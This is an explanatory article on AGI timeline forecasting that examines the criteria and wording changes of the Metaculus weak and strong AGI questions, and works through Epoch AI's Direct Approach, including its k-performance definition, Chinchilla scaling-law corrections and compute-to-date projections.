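Anthony describes the four tests for weak AGI as "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human", but two of them are harder than that suggests. By definition, three-quarters of students score below the 75th percentile on the SAT, and OpenAI's 2018 agent beat the average human player at Montezuma's Revenge even though it usually missed two rooms.

The strong AGI question has a very different standard. Its tests are "all completable by at least some humans", which could mean that different people complete different tests. A doctor might do well on the medical questions in MMLU and a lawyer on the legal ones, while a programmer solves the APPS problems and a hobbyist builds the car. Very few people, if any, could pass every test, so a system that did would have a wider range of skills than almost any individual, though each skill might be no better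 than an ordinary specialist's.

### One system

Both questions require a "unified" system. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or to describe its progress and identify objects while it plays the game or builds the model. According to both questions, this requirement is meant to exclude a system "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one of the tests, rather than to add a test of introspection.

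That distinction was fairly clear in 2020. A program that played Atari games had almost nothing in common with one that answered questions, so it would have been obvious if a developer had simply put the two behind the same menu.

The distinction is harder to apply to current AI agents, which are language models that use other software. A model might write a small program, train it to play Montezuma's Revenge and report on its progress. The model would have managed the whole job by itself and could talk about it, but the specialised program would have done the playing. The clause doesn't settle whether this counts. Some people would call it cheating, while others would say that writing the program is a more impressive sign of general ability than playing the game.

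A trader on Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of "Montezuma's revenge" and the "unified system" requirement. When that market opened, the Metaculus forecast was 18 October 2025. The Metaculus question was still open a year after that date, so the trader's caution was justified.

### How the questions resolve

A system doesn't have to take any of the tests, because either question can resolve on a credible statement from its developers that it would pass.

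A committee of the strong AGI question's author and two AI experts can also resolve it by majority vote, even if nobody has given a demonstration or made a statement. Two people could therefore settle a question that about 1,900 have forecast. A sensible committee would probably wait for good evidence, but it could also decide that a system obviously qualifies without a demonstration that it can build a toy car.

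The question resolves to the date when the system was first publicly described, which may be earlier than the date of the decision. If a hobbyist showed in 2027 that Astra could pass all the weak AGI tests, Anthony and the two experts who settle disputes with him might choose a date in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra.

On 26 October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for weak AGI was 3 September 2027. The lower quartile was 23 September 2026, so a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may have thought that a qualifying system already existed and that its date would be set retrospectively. Others may not have updated old predictions.

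### How the wording has changed

Neither question has resolved, but both have changed. The weak AGI question's title originally included "Artificial General Intelligence" without "weakly". A copy from March 2023, which circulated as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), has the new title but the same four criteria, including the limit on SAT exams.

Because the question's title changed, a 2021 headline about "AGI" and a 2023 headline about "weak AGI" may refer to the same list of tests. The new title is more accurate, but a reader who compared the two headlines might think that forecasters had lowered their standards.

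By 2026 the question no longer included the limit on SAT exams. Removing it made the question easier to satisfy, or at least dropped a condition that developers of large models could hardly have shown they met.

The strong AGI question has become easier too. The older version required an average of 90% on MMLU and at least 75% in every subject. The copy from 15 March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* keeps only the average. A system that scored 100% in 52 subjects and zero in the other five would average 91%, which meets the new requirement but not the old one. Real models' scores vary much less across subjects, but a single subject below 75% was enough to fail the old version.

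The same copy shows how much the criteria depend on other people's web pages. For the Ferrari model, it links to an archived page of assembly guides from De Agostini, a publisher known for selling model kits in instalments.

These edits make the forecast history a little harder to interpret. If the median moves a few months earlier, forecasters may now expect faster AI progress, or an edit may have removed a difficult condition.

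### Why a list of tests takes longer than one test

On the Metaculus questions, general AI arrives only when a system meets the last of the criteria, however early the others are met.

Suppose that a forecaster gives each of four criteria a 50% chance of being met by 2030. If the criteria are independent, the chance that all four are met by then is

0.5⁴ = 0.0625,

or about 6%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that they are all met together or not at all, the chance is 50%. The forecaster's opinion of each test is the same in both cases, but the answer to the question differs by a factor of eight. To reach 50% for the whole list with independent criteria, the forecaster would have to give each one about 84%.

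The effect on dates can be just as large. Suppose that each test has the same constant yearly chance of being passed, and that this gives a median wait of five years. With four independent tests, the median wait for the whole list is the *t* that solves

(1 − 2^(−*t*/5))⁴ = 0.5,

which is about 13 years. None of the tests is especially difficult in this example. The extra eight years come entirely from having to wait for all of them.

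The criteria on the Metaculus lists are probably correlated, but not perfectly. A better general model would do better at exams, programming and conversation. It might also help with robotics, but robotics requires hardware too, such as mechanical hands.

Once a test is clearly within reach, it no longer affects the calculation much. The weak AGI question now depends almost entirely on Montezuma's Revenge and on whether one system can do everything. For the strong AGI question, a forecaster might give 95% to the exam questions by some date, 80% to the programming, 50% to the Turing test and 40% to the robotics. The chance of meeting all four criteria is then 15% if they are independent. If they are as strongly correlated as possible, it is 40%, because meeting all four can't be more likely than meeting the least likely one. Even if the forecaster became certain about the exams and the programming,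 the upper limit would still be 40%.

### What has the forecast been tracking?

The early forecasts for weak AGI were very late. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), the forecast in July 2023 was about 25 years earlier than the one in early 2020. This was a repost of an article by the technology news site The Decoder, which also gave a forecast of October 2042 from about a year before. These are the medians over time, with the early 2020 figure worked out from that 25-year difference:

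| When | Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | | Lifeboat Foundation |
| About mid-2022 | October 2042 | | The Decoder |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | October 2026 | | Anthony's question |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | | Anthony's question |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | Anthony's question, Metaculus |
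| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

The big drop between 2022 and 2023 looks like a response to the rapid improvement in language models during that period. Forecasters who had expected weak AGI in the 2040s changed their minds.

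The next change is harder to explain in the same way. In July 2023, the median forecast for weak AGI was about 30 months away. In June 2026, it was still 24 months away, so it had slipped by 29 months in 35 months. Yet by Mollick's count, a model passed the Turing test in that period, and general models became much better at games.

Forecasters may have been too optimistic in 2023, which would explain part of the slippage. But the forecast would also slip if the main obstacle was that nobody had a reason to run the tests, because each year without a demonstration pushes it back even if the models improve. An AI company gains little from proving that its flagship model can play a game from 1984, particularly when a smaller, more specialised program could do it in 2018.

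Money isn't much of an obstacle to resolving the weak AGI question. The Portal run would have cost $571 in API fees, but CozyBlaze's $200 subscription covered it. An enthusiast could presumably attempt Montezuma's Revenge for a similar amount, then give the same model an SAT paper and a set of Winograd schemas. The Turing test would need participants, but psychologists have already run several. The remaining steps are to combine these tests and persuade Anthony and his experts that the result counts.

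The strong AGI question requires far more, and its median forecast slipped even faster, moving 34 months later in the 16 months between February 2025 and June 2026. Robotics is an obvious possible explanation, but we can't tell from the medians alone whether forecasters were thinking about robots at all.

Some Metaculus users may have been answering the title of the question more than its criteria. Longterm Wiki's copy of the page from March 2026 lists "key factors" that users thought would affect the date. A Chinese war with Taiwan got 84 votes and strong US regulation of AI companies got 52. Other entries were about funding, power supply, agents that can carry out long tasks, and AI alignment. None of the eight visible factors mentioned robot hands, model cars or who would organise a two-hour Turing test. This looks like a list of influences on AI in general, though the people who voted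 may not be typical of those who made forecasts.

Both forecasts then reversed sharply. Between 20 June and 26 October 2026, the median for weak AGI moved almost ten months earlier and the median for strong AGI moved 27 months earlier. Astra appeared in September, so the most natural explanation is that forecasters were reacting to better models. It's a bit surprising that the strong AGI forecast moved so much further, since Astra is a software release and didn't show that an AI could assemble the car. Forecasters may expect better models to speed up robotics. They may also have decided that the committee would be lenient about the car, or have been thinking of "general AI" in a looser sense.

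Another Metaculus forecast suggests that the strong AGI criteria may be met later than what people usually mean by advanced AI. In October 2026, 357 forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI to arrive 28 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for strong AGI. Medians don't strictly add up, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence. But if the comparison is even roughly right, some forecasters expect a machine far more intelligent than any human to exist before one that meets the strong AGI criteria, which include assembling a model Ferrari.

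## How does the Direct Approach define human-expert level?

The Direct Approach defines human-expert level by the length of text that an expert judge needs to tell a model from a human expert, rather than by tests involving exams, video games or model cars. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) converts that length into a prediction error, then estimates how much computation training a model with that error would need.

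The Direct Approach uses Turing's assumption that "indistinguishability implies competence", meaning that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model must be at least as good as the expert. This assumption is open to dispute, but the calculation is the same whether or not it's true.

### Barnett's first attempt

Barnett had tried a simpler version in 2021. A language model reads text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if the probability was 50% and 4.6 nats if it was 1%. The average over a lot of text is the model's cross-entropy loss.

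Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because people's writing isn't fully predictable. This minimum loss is the entropy of the text. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English has an entropy of between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character (a bit is 0.69 nats). In *Forecasting progress in language models*, Barnett fitted a straight line to the record scores on each of several benchmarks and calculated when the lines would reach 0.6 bits per character, which he called "human-level". The median date was June 2022.

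The target is to match the process that produces human text, which is much harder than guessing the next letter as well as a person does, so "human-level" is a slightly misleading name for it. People are bad at this kind of guessing, and GPT-3 had already beaten Shannon's upper figure, which came from experiments with human guessers. Barnett acknowledged that a model with no avoidable error would technically be superhuman.

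The straight lines were a bigger problem because they eventually fall below the entropy, which no model's loss can do. Measurements from many training runs show a curve that flattens out instead.

### Why the target can't be zero error

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this scaling law to their losses:

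L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy of natural text. The other two terms are the additional loss from having a finite model and finite data. Doubling N reduces the second term by 21% and doubling D reduces the third by 18%, but neither term ever reaches zero, so reaching a loss of E would take infinite computation.

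Barnett and Besiroglu's solution is to ask how close to E is close enough. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats,

so its avoidable loss is about 0.247 nats per token. To say whether that is a lot, we need to know how easily a judge could detect it.

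### What a judge can learn from one token

It's easier to start with coins. Suppose a real coin lands heads 90% of the time and an imitation lands heads 80% of the time. A model that has learned the imitation's odds will predict the real coin slightly badly. Its average surprise is 0.362 nats per flip, while the real coin's entropy is 0.325. The difference, 0.037 nats, is the KL divergence between the two coins. In general,

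cross-entropy loss = entropy + KL divergence.

This matches the scaling law, with E as the entropy and the other two terms as the KL divergence.

Now suppose that a judge knows the odds of both coins, watches a series of flips, and has to decide which coin is producing them. Heads is 9/8 times as likely from the real coin, so each head counts for the real coin by ln(9/8) = 0.118. Tails is twice as likely from the imitation, so each tail counts against the real coin by ln 2 = 0.693. If the flips do come from the real coin, the judge gains on average

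0.9 × 0.118 − 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.037

nats of evidence per flip. This is the KL divergence again. The extra surprise that a model suffers because it is wrong equals the evidence that an ideal judge gains from each observation, which is why Barnett and Besiroglu can translate a training loss into a statement about judges.

### How long the judge needs

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how many flips such a judge needs. The judge starts at 50–50, adds up the evidence after every flip, and stops when confidence in either answer reaches a threshold γ.

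Take γ = 90%. That is odds of 9 to 1, so the judge stops when the total reaches ln 9 = 2.197 in either direction. A judge who stops at 90% confidence is right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time. The average total in the correct direction is therefore

0.9 × 2.197 − 0.1 × 2.197 = 1.758.

At 0.037 nats per flip, that takes about 48 flips. The general formula, for a judge who starts with no preference, is

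average number of observations ≈ (2γ − 1) × ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / KL.

Halving the KL divergence doubles the time the judge needs. The formula is approximate because it assumes the judge stops exactly at the threshold, but the last flip usually pushes the total slightly past it.

### k-performance

Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the average number of samples from the model that a judge needs to distinguish it reliably from a human expert doing the same task. The judge is also a trained expert, and can have tools or unlimited time if the test's designer allows them.

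Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program with a k-performance of 250 relative to a grandmaster. If one sample is one move, the grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to recognise the program. Most games end long before that, so they infer that the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster, or better. The computation needed to train it is then an upper bound on the amount needed for a grandmaster-level program.

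### The slowdown factor

A human judge doesn't know the exact probability of every move or word, and will miss most of the available evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore estimate how much text a human needs by multiplying the amount the ideal judge needs by a slowdown factor, such as 53.

They offer two explanations of the factor. People may update too timidly, moving only 1/53 as far as the evidence warrants, or they may notice only 1/53 of the evidence and update correctly on it. For example, a person looking for signs of AI in a picture checks for obvious artefacts, while an ideal judge could learn something from a single pixel.

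The slowdown would be fairly easy to measure. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time until they are 90% confident about whether a person or a model wrote it. The volunteers would earn rewards for speed and for accurate confidence, and the researchers would compare the volunteers' times with the ideal judge's. Repeating this with several models would show whether the slowdown is constant across models.

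*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) questions whether human judges differ from an ideal judge only in updating more slowly, since judges who update too slowly could notice this and speed up. The review suggests that people also make outright errors, taking evidence for one answer as evidence for the other.

### From coins to text

Unlike coin flips, the words in a text depend on one another, so the judge has to compare how likely each token is given all the tokens before it. The evidence still adds up token by token, but some tokens provide much more of it than others.

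Barnett and Besiroglu model language as "stationary" and "ergodic" so that they can treat the average as constant. Roughly, this means that the statistical properties of the text don't change as it goes on, and that a long enough sample is representative of the whole. They acknowledge that real language isn't like this. According to the review, it is also unclear whether the assumption holds for texts that contain new scientific discoveries, which matters because scientific papers are the main application.

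The scaling law and the definition also concern different kinds of text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models mostly on web pages and books, so the KL divergence measures how far a model is from the average author of that mixture. The calculation treats this as if it were the distance from a human expert.

### A worked case

Epoch AI chose the scientific paper as its reference length, because it thinks that AI which could cheaply automate research would be transformative. The average paper in 2014 had 8.4 pages. At 500 words per page and 0.75 words per token, that is 5,600 tokens. (Epoch's footnote has "0.75 tokens/word", which is the wrong way round, but its total is right.)

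This is the calculation for a judge who stops at 90% confidence, using Epoch's median slowdown of 53:

1. Chinchilla's KL divergence is 0.247, so an ideal judge needs 1.758 / 0.247 ≈ 7 tokens to recognise its output.
2. A human judge needs 53 times as many, or about 380 tokens. That is a page or less.
3. For a human to need 5,600 tokens, an ideal judge has to need about 105. The model's KL divergence must then be 1.758 / 105 ≈ 0.017 nats, a fifteenth of Chinchilla's.
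4. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations (FLOP). The cheapest way to get the KL divergence down to 0.017 is a model with about 8 × 10¹³ parameters, trained on about 4 × 10¹⁶ tokens.
5. The total is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

That is roughly 35 million times the computation used for Chinchilla. The model would be about 5,000 times larger than the biggest one Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit their law.

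The total computation also rises steeply with the length of text, *k*. Under this law, the computation is proportional to *k* raised to a power of about 6.5 (1/α + 1/β). Doubling *k* multiplies the computation by about 90, and ten times as much computation raises *k* by only 42%. Barnett and Besiroglu call the relationship between computation and k-performance linear, but it is a straight line only on their chart, where both axes are logarithmic.

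### The constants were wrong

Because the relationship is so steep, small errors in the scaling law have large effects, and the published law did contain errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate it in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original results, so they recovered data for 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot.

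The published formula fitted these points badly, and its margins of error were far too narrow. By their estimate, margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably ran fewer than 500. The formula also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20.

There were two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the hundreds of billions. Their fitting program had also stopped before it found the best answer, because they averaged the errors over the data points when they should have added them up. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The refitted law is

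L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

and it recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla's designers did.

A separate fit gives a useful check. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to training runs on C4, a collection of web text. Here is the worked case with each set of constants:

| Constants | Chinchilla's KL (nats) | Tokens a human needs to spot Chinchilla | FLOP for a 5,600-token paper | Effect of doubling *k* on FLOP |
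|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.247 | 380 | 2.1 × 10³¹ | × 91 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.227 | 410 | 1.1 × 10³¹ | × 88 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.157 | 600 | 1.7 × 10²⁹ | × 49 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.155 | 600 | 1.9 × 10²⁹ | × 51 |

The refit lowers the requirement by a factor of about 120. Rounding accounts for less than a factor of two of that reduction, though it explains most of the poor fit to the existing data. The rest comes from the program stopping early. Convergence Analysis put the refitted constants into Epoch's code and got earlier dates for transformative AI.

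The two lower figures agree well, but they aren't fully independent, because the C4 fit also uses data from Hoffmann and colleagues. The refit also depends heavily on which runs it includes. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs that had unusually little data for their model size. Including them changes the fitted constants and lowers the estimate to about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure in the table.

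E is probably the hardest constant to estimate. The refit raised it from 1.69 to 1.82, and the difference is half of Chinchilla's KL divergence under the old law. The new estimate still has a standard error of 0.03 nats, almost twice the KL divergence of 0.017 that a paper requires. If a lab trained a model that met the threshold, nobody could confirm it from the loss, because they wouldn't know E precisely enough to calculate the model's KL divergence.

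*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) concludes that the original guidance on how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more data holds up well. The Direct Approach, however, needs the absolute size of the remaining error at scales far beyond the data used to fit the scaling law. A law that gives the right division can still be wrong about that error.

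The shape of the Chinchilla formula could also be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed some curvature in their results that the formula leaves out. *Skaling* (2026) compares the formula with a newer alternative. When both were fitted to a full set of training runs, their errors on the most distant predictions were similar. When both were fitted to a restricted set, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large as the alternative's.

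Epoch's web page gives A as 306. This looks like a misprint, because the appendix by Hoffmann and colleagues gives 406.4, and Besiroglu and colleagues quote the same number. If Epoch's simulation did use 306, the paper-length requirement would be 0.9 × 10³¹ FLOP instead of 2.1 × 10³¹, a small difference compared with the effect of the refit.

### How strict is a paper-length threshold?

A k-performance of 5,600 means that a judge needs to read one paper, on average, to become 90% confident of who wrote it. If the evidence comes in many small pieces, a judge who reads exactly one paper and then has to choose will be right about 83% of the time. A machine that judges caught that often would have failed badly in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests.

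The chess example has the same weakness. After a 100-move game, the grandmaster would identify the program whose k-performance is 250 about 72% of the time.

For the judge to be right only 60% of the time after reading a full paper, the k-performance would have to be about 77,000 tokens, or 14 papers. That takes about 5 × 10³⁸ FLOP with the original constants and about 4 × 10³⁵ with the refitted ones. The computation needed to be "indistinguishable over a paper" can therefore differ by more than six orders of magnitude, depending on how often the judge is allowed to be right.

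The assumptions about the judge also matter, though less than this. Barnett and Besiroglu treat their two explanations of the slowdown as equivalent, but these give different waiting times despite having the same average update per token. A timid judge who claims to be 90% sure has seen enough evidence to be almost certain, and needs about 25% more text to make that claim than a judge who misses most of the evidence. For a fixed *k*, that difference changes the required computation by a factor of about four.

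The formula also measures the evidence in the wrong direction. Training loss measures how much a judge learns from human text, while k-performance depends on how much the judge learns from the model's text. The two rates are usually close if the imitation is good, but rare giveaways can make them differ. For example, a model might write perfectly except that one token in a thousand is a word no human would use. The KL divergence calculated from its loss is 0.001 nats, so the formula gives about 1,760 tokens for an ideal judge. An ideal judge reading the model's output would stop after about 890, because the first such word identifies the writer as a model. The review discusses a similar problem with occasional clear tells, such as badly drawn hands in AI art, but says they shouldn't cause much error. In this example they halve *k*, which changes the computation by a factor of 90 under the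 original law.

### Where the numbers for k and slowdown come from

Epoch didn't measure either quantity. It asked its own staff for estimates and averaged them, using an arithmetic or a geometric mean depending on which seemed more appropriate. These are the resulting distributions, both lognormal, which means that they are bell curves on a logarithmic scale:

| Quantity | Median | Range Epoch gives | Width of that range |
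|---|---|---|---|
| *k* needed for transformative AI | About 21,000 tokens | 2,000 to 222,000 (80% of the probability) | 2.0 orders of magnitude |
| Slowdown factor | 53.1 | 9.84 to 290 (70% of the probability) | 1.5 orders of magnitude |

The median for *k*, which follows from the range, is nearly four times the length of an average paper. This means Epoch's staff wanted a stricter standard than the worked example uses. Epoch calls the slowdown perhaps the most subjective number in its model.

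Two orders of magnitude is not a wide range for a guess about something nobody has measured, but it becomes much wider in the computation required, which depends on *k* divided by the slowdown, raised to the power 6.5. If the two guesses are independent, the original constants give a median requirement of about 10³⁵ FLOP, and the middle 80% of the distribution spans 18 orders of magnitude, from about 10²⁶ to 10⁴⁴. This range doesn't include any doubt about the scaling law.

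Barnett and Besiroglu criticise Cotra's Biological Anchors model for spreading its estimate over more than 20 orders of magnitude, but their own estimate is hardly narrower. They reply, fairly, that experiments could reduce their uncertainty. Measuring the slowdown would remove a large part of it. They also suggest applying the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where people already know how much computation it took to master the game.

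Epoch also lets the scaling-law constants vary, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each exponent. Lowering both exponents by that much raises the paper-length requirement to about 2 × 10³⁷ FLOP, and raising both lowers it to about 10²⁷. Some of this spread is artificial, because Epoch draws each constant separately even though the constants have to move together to stay consistent with existing models. For example, if the exponents fall while A and B stay the same, Chinchilla's KL divergence comes out at 0.95 nats, nearly four times the fitted value.

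### Why the result is a soft upper bound

Epoch calls the resulting figure a "soft upper bound" on the computation needed for transformative AI. It is an upper bound because imitating an expert perfectly is harder than doing the expert's job. A program can play excellent Go in a style that is clearly not human, and an AI scientist could produce valuable research in papers that any reader would recognise as machine-written. Less computation might also be enough if developers find a more efficient way to automate good reasoning than training a model to copy human text, or if AI transforms the economy through something other than science.

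The upper bound is soft because it depends on the estimates that go into it. Epoch claims that the true requirement probably won't exceed the bound for a given set of parameter values. If the real slowdown is ten times higher or lower than 53, the bound moves by more than six orders of magnitude. The review describes the result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on, among other things, the scaling law continuing to hold and the simplifications about language and judges causing little error. The bound would also fail if a model could imitate expert text without having the expertise.

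An upper bound is not very useful for predicting a date unless you know roughly how far it is above the true value. Epoch thinks the gap is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude, if models that predict the next token remain the dominant kind of AI. In July 2023 it adjusted its model to move each estimate towards 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time. On a logarithmic scale, each estimate keeps 5/7 of its distance from that point, a fraction Epoch doesn't derive from anything. For example, 10³² becomes 10³⁰ and 10³⁹ becomes 10³⁵.

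Applying the adjustment to the median of 10³⁵ FLOP gives about 10³² FLOP. Barnett reached a similar figure by judgment. In a comment on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, he centred his own distribution at about 10³² FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. He had lowered the original estimate by a few orders of magnitude because it was an upper bound.

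## How does the Direct Approach get from a threshold to a date?

The Direct Approach turns its compute requirement into a date by estimating when a developer will be able to afford that much computation. Epoch AI projects spending on the largest training run, the computation each dollar buys, and progress in algorithms. Multiplying these projections gives effective compute, the amount of computation a developer would need to get the same result with 2023 algorithms. The forecast date for transformative AI is the first year in which effective compute exceeds the requirement.

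Epoch simulates this many times, drawing new values for the inputs and the requirement each time. The probability of TAI by 2040, for example, is the share of simulations that meet their requirement by then.

### The three inputs

Spending starts at $61 million in 2023, which comes from a tentative guess at the cost of GPT-4. It then grows by 146% to 246% a year (an 80% range, like Epoch's other ranges here), so in a typical simulation it almost triples every year. To stop a training run from costing more than the whole world economy, Epoch limits spending to a share of gross world product (GWP). The median limit is 0.14%, or about $165 billion in 2023. If the trend gives spending of *v* and the limit is *l*, actual spending is

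*l* × (1 − e^(−*v*/*l*)).

This lowers projected spending by 5% when the trend is at a tenth of the limit and by 37% when the trend reaches the limit. After that, spending soon grows only as fast as the world economy, at about 1.9% a year.

Epoch starts with hardware that provides 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. It assumes that a top chip costs $5,000 and that developers replace chips sooner when new ones improve faster. Developers keep a chip for three years if speeds rise by 30% a year, and for 12 years if speeds don't rise at all. Chips designed specifically for AI add a further gain of up to 250-fold.

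The estimate of algorithmic progress comes from image recognition, where the computation needed for a given score has fallen by about 60% a year (0.4 orders of magnitude). Epoch's staff guessed how far this would carry over to potentially transformative models, and their median multiplier was 0.66. That leaves about 0.27 orders of magnitude of progress a year. Total progress is capped, with a median cap of about five orders of magnitude.

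Here is a simplified run that uses a central value for each input and assumes that general chip speeds rise by 30% a year:

| Quantity | 2023 | Growth per year | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $61 million | × 2.96, before the limit | $90 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | × 1.64 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1 | × 1.84 | 72 |
| Effective compute (FLOP) | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | × 8.9, before the limit | 8 × 10³¹ |

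Spending supplies about half of this growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Once spending reaches its limit in the early 2030s, effective compute triples each year instead of growing ninefold. The model's median date is 2029, but it still gives a 10% chance that TAI arrives after 2084, because a simulation that doesn't reach its compute requirement before this slowdown may take decades longer to do so.

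### What event does the model date?

Epoch's page variously describes TAI as "achievable", "trained" and "deployed", but the simulation only checks whether the largest training run is big enough. It assumes that a big enough run will succeed.

The model also sets no limit on training data. The paper-length example in the previous section needed 4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, almost 30,000 times as many as Chinchilla used. Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in May 2023, thought data was unlikely to hold back general AI progress for long. He cited an estimate that low-quality internet text could keep datasets growing until at least 2030, and suggested that models could also learn from video or from text they generate themselves. He was less confident about tasks that need scarce, high-quality data, such as robotics.

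A successful training run wouldn't immediately transform the economy. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* (2024) points out that people must adopt TAI widely before it transforms society. Barnett estimated that all the AI chips in the world in 2023 could support at most about 10 million human-equivalent workers, even with software as efficient as the human brain. The human labour force is about 3 billion. Since a new chip factory takes about three years to build, a lab could meet the model's condition well before the economy changed much.

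### The two adjustments

Epoch makes two adjustments to the requirement before comparing it with effective compute.

The first adjustment accounts for TAI not having appeared by 2023. Barnett's original version, in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, left this out and so gave some probability to TAI already existing. To correct this, Epoch assumes that if the requirement is *T*, a training run of size *C* produces TAI at a rate of (*C*/*T*)^0.3 per year. It then represents the history of AI as eight years with runs of 10¹⁷ FLOP, two years at 10²³ and one year at 10²⁵.

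If the requirement were 10²⁵ FLOP, the expected number of arrivals over those years would be 0.03 + 0.50 + 1 = 1.53. The chance of seeing none would be e^(−1.53), or 22%, so Epoch gives that requirement 22% of its original weight. A requirement of 10²³ keeps 0.2% of its weight, one of 10²⁷ keeps 68%, and anything above 10³⁰ keeps at least 95%. Epoch then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

The exponent of 0.3 makes this adjustment gradual, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. Under the adjustment, a run with a hundredth of the required compute has a 22% chance of producing TAI within a year, while in the main simulation it has no chance.

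The other adjustment, the 5/7 rescaling towards 10²⁵ FLOP, has some logic to it. If 10²⁵ FLOP was too little and the upper bound is sound, the true requirement lies between them, but it could as easily be 4/7 or 6/7 of the way up.

To see how much the adjustments matter, take the unadjusted distribution from the previous section. These are the approximate medians after each adjustment, with the year when the simplified run reaches them:

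| Adjustments | Median requirement (FLOP) | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10³⁵ | 2036 |
| No TAI by 2023 | 10³⁶ | 2038 |
| 5/7 rescaling | 10³² | 2031 |
| Both | 10³³ | 2032 |

The rescaling therefore brings the date forward by about six years, while the other adjustment delays it by a year or two. With a fraction of 4/7 the date would be 2030, and with 6/7 it would be 2035. Epoch's published median is 2029, so this simplified run doesn't exactly reproduce the full simulation. But it suggests that the choice of fraction affects the median about as much as any of the measured trends.

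### How the forecast moved

The model's output has changed a good deal since 2023. Rose Hadshar recorded an early version when she compared Epoch's inputs with those of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Convergence Analysis recorded another in early 2024, and also ran a separate notebook of Epoch's code with the original and the corrected scaling laws:

| Version | Median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
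|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early default, 2023 | 2036 | | 70% | 80% |
| Default in early 2024 | 2033 | | | 79% |
| Latest published default | 2029 | 57% | 85% | 91% |
| XPT experts' inputs | 2052 | | 49% | 74% |
| XPT superforecasters' inputs | 2065 | | 38% | 66% |
| Notebook, original scaling law | 2054 | 10% | 43% | 83% |
| Notebook, corrected scaling law | 2044 | 19% | 62% | 89% |

The latest version gives a 10% chance of TAI by 2025.

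Updates listed in the change log account for part of the move from 2036 to 2029. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its range for spending growth from 34–91% a year to 146–246%. In the simplified run, that change alone moves the date from 2035 to 2032. Epoch also slightly raised its range for algorithmic progress, from 0.21–0.65 to 0.244–0.775 orders of magnitude a year.

The new spending range is questionable. Epoch switched from the trend for the very largest training runs to the trend for all significant runs because it considered this "a more sound approach", but the model is supposed to predict the cost of the largest run. According to the same page, spending on large-scale runs grew by 26% to 151% a year from 2015 to 2022, so almost all of the new range is above that historical range.

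In January 2024, Epoch also stopped normalising its results. The charts had previously shown only the simulations in which TAI arrived by 2100, so the probabilities always added up to 100% by then. Including the other simulations makes TAI look later, so the change can't explain why the median moved earlier. If Epoch still normalised the latest figures, the 57% for 2030 would be 63%.

Something else must also have changed, because the probability of TAI by 2100 rose from 79% in early 2024 to 91%. Faster growth in spending or algorithms can't explain much of that increase, since both should reach their limits long before 2100 in most simulations. The requirement or one of the limits probably changed, but no such change is listed in the log. The page's appendix still has the old range for spending growth and an even older one for algorithms, so some versions may have mixed old and new inputs.

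The notebook results aren't directly comparable with the others. *Now this is forecasting* warns that the notebook seems to use different assumptions about the judge and a different way of generating the requirement. But comparing the notebook's two versions shows that correcting the scaling law brings the median forward by ten years.

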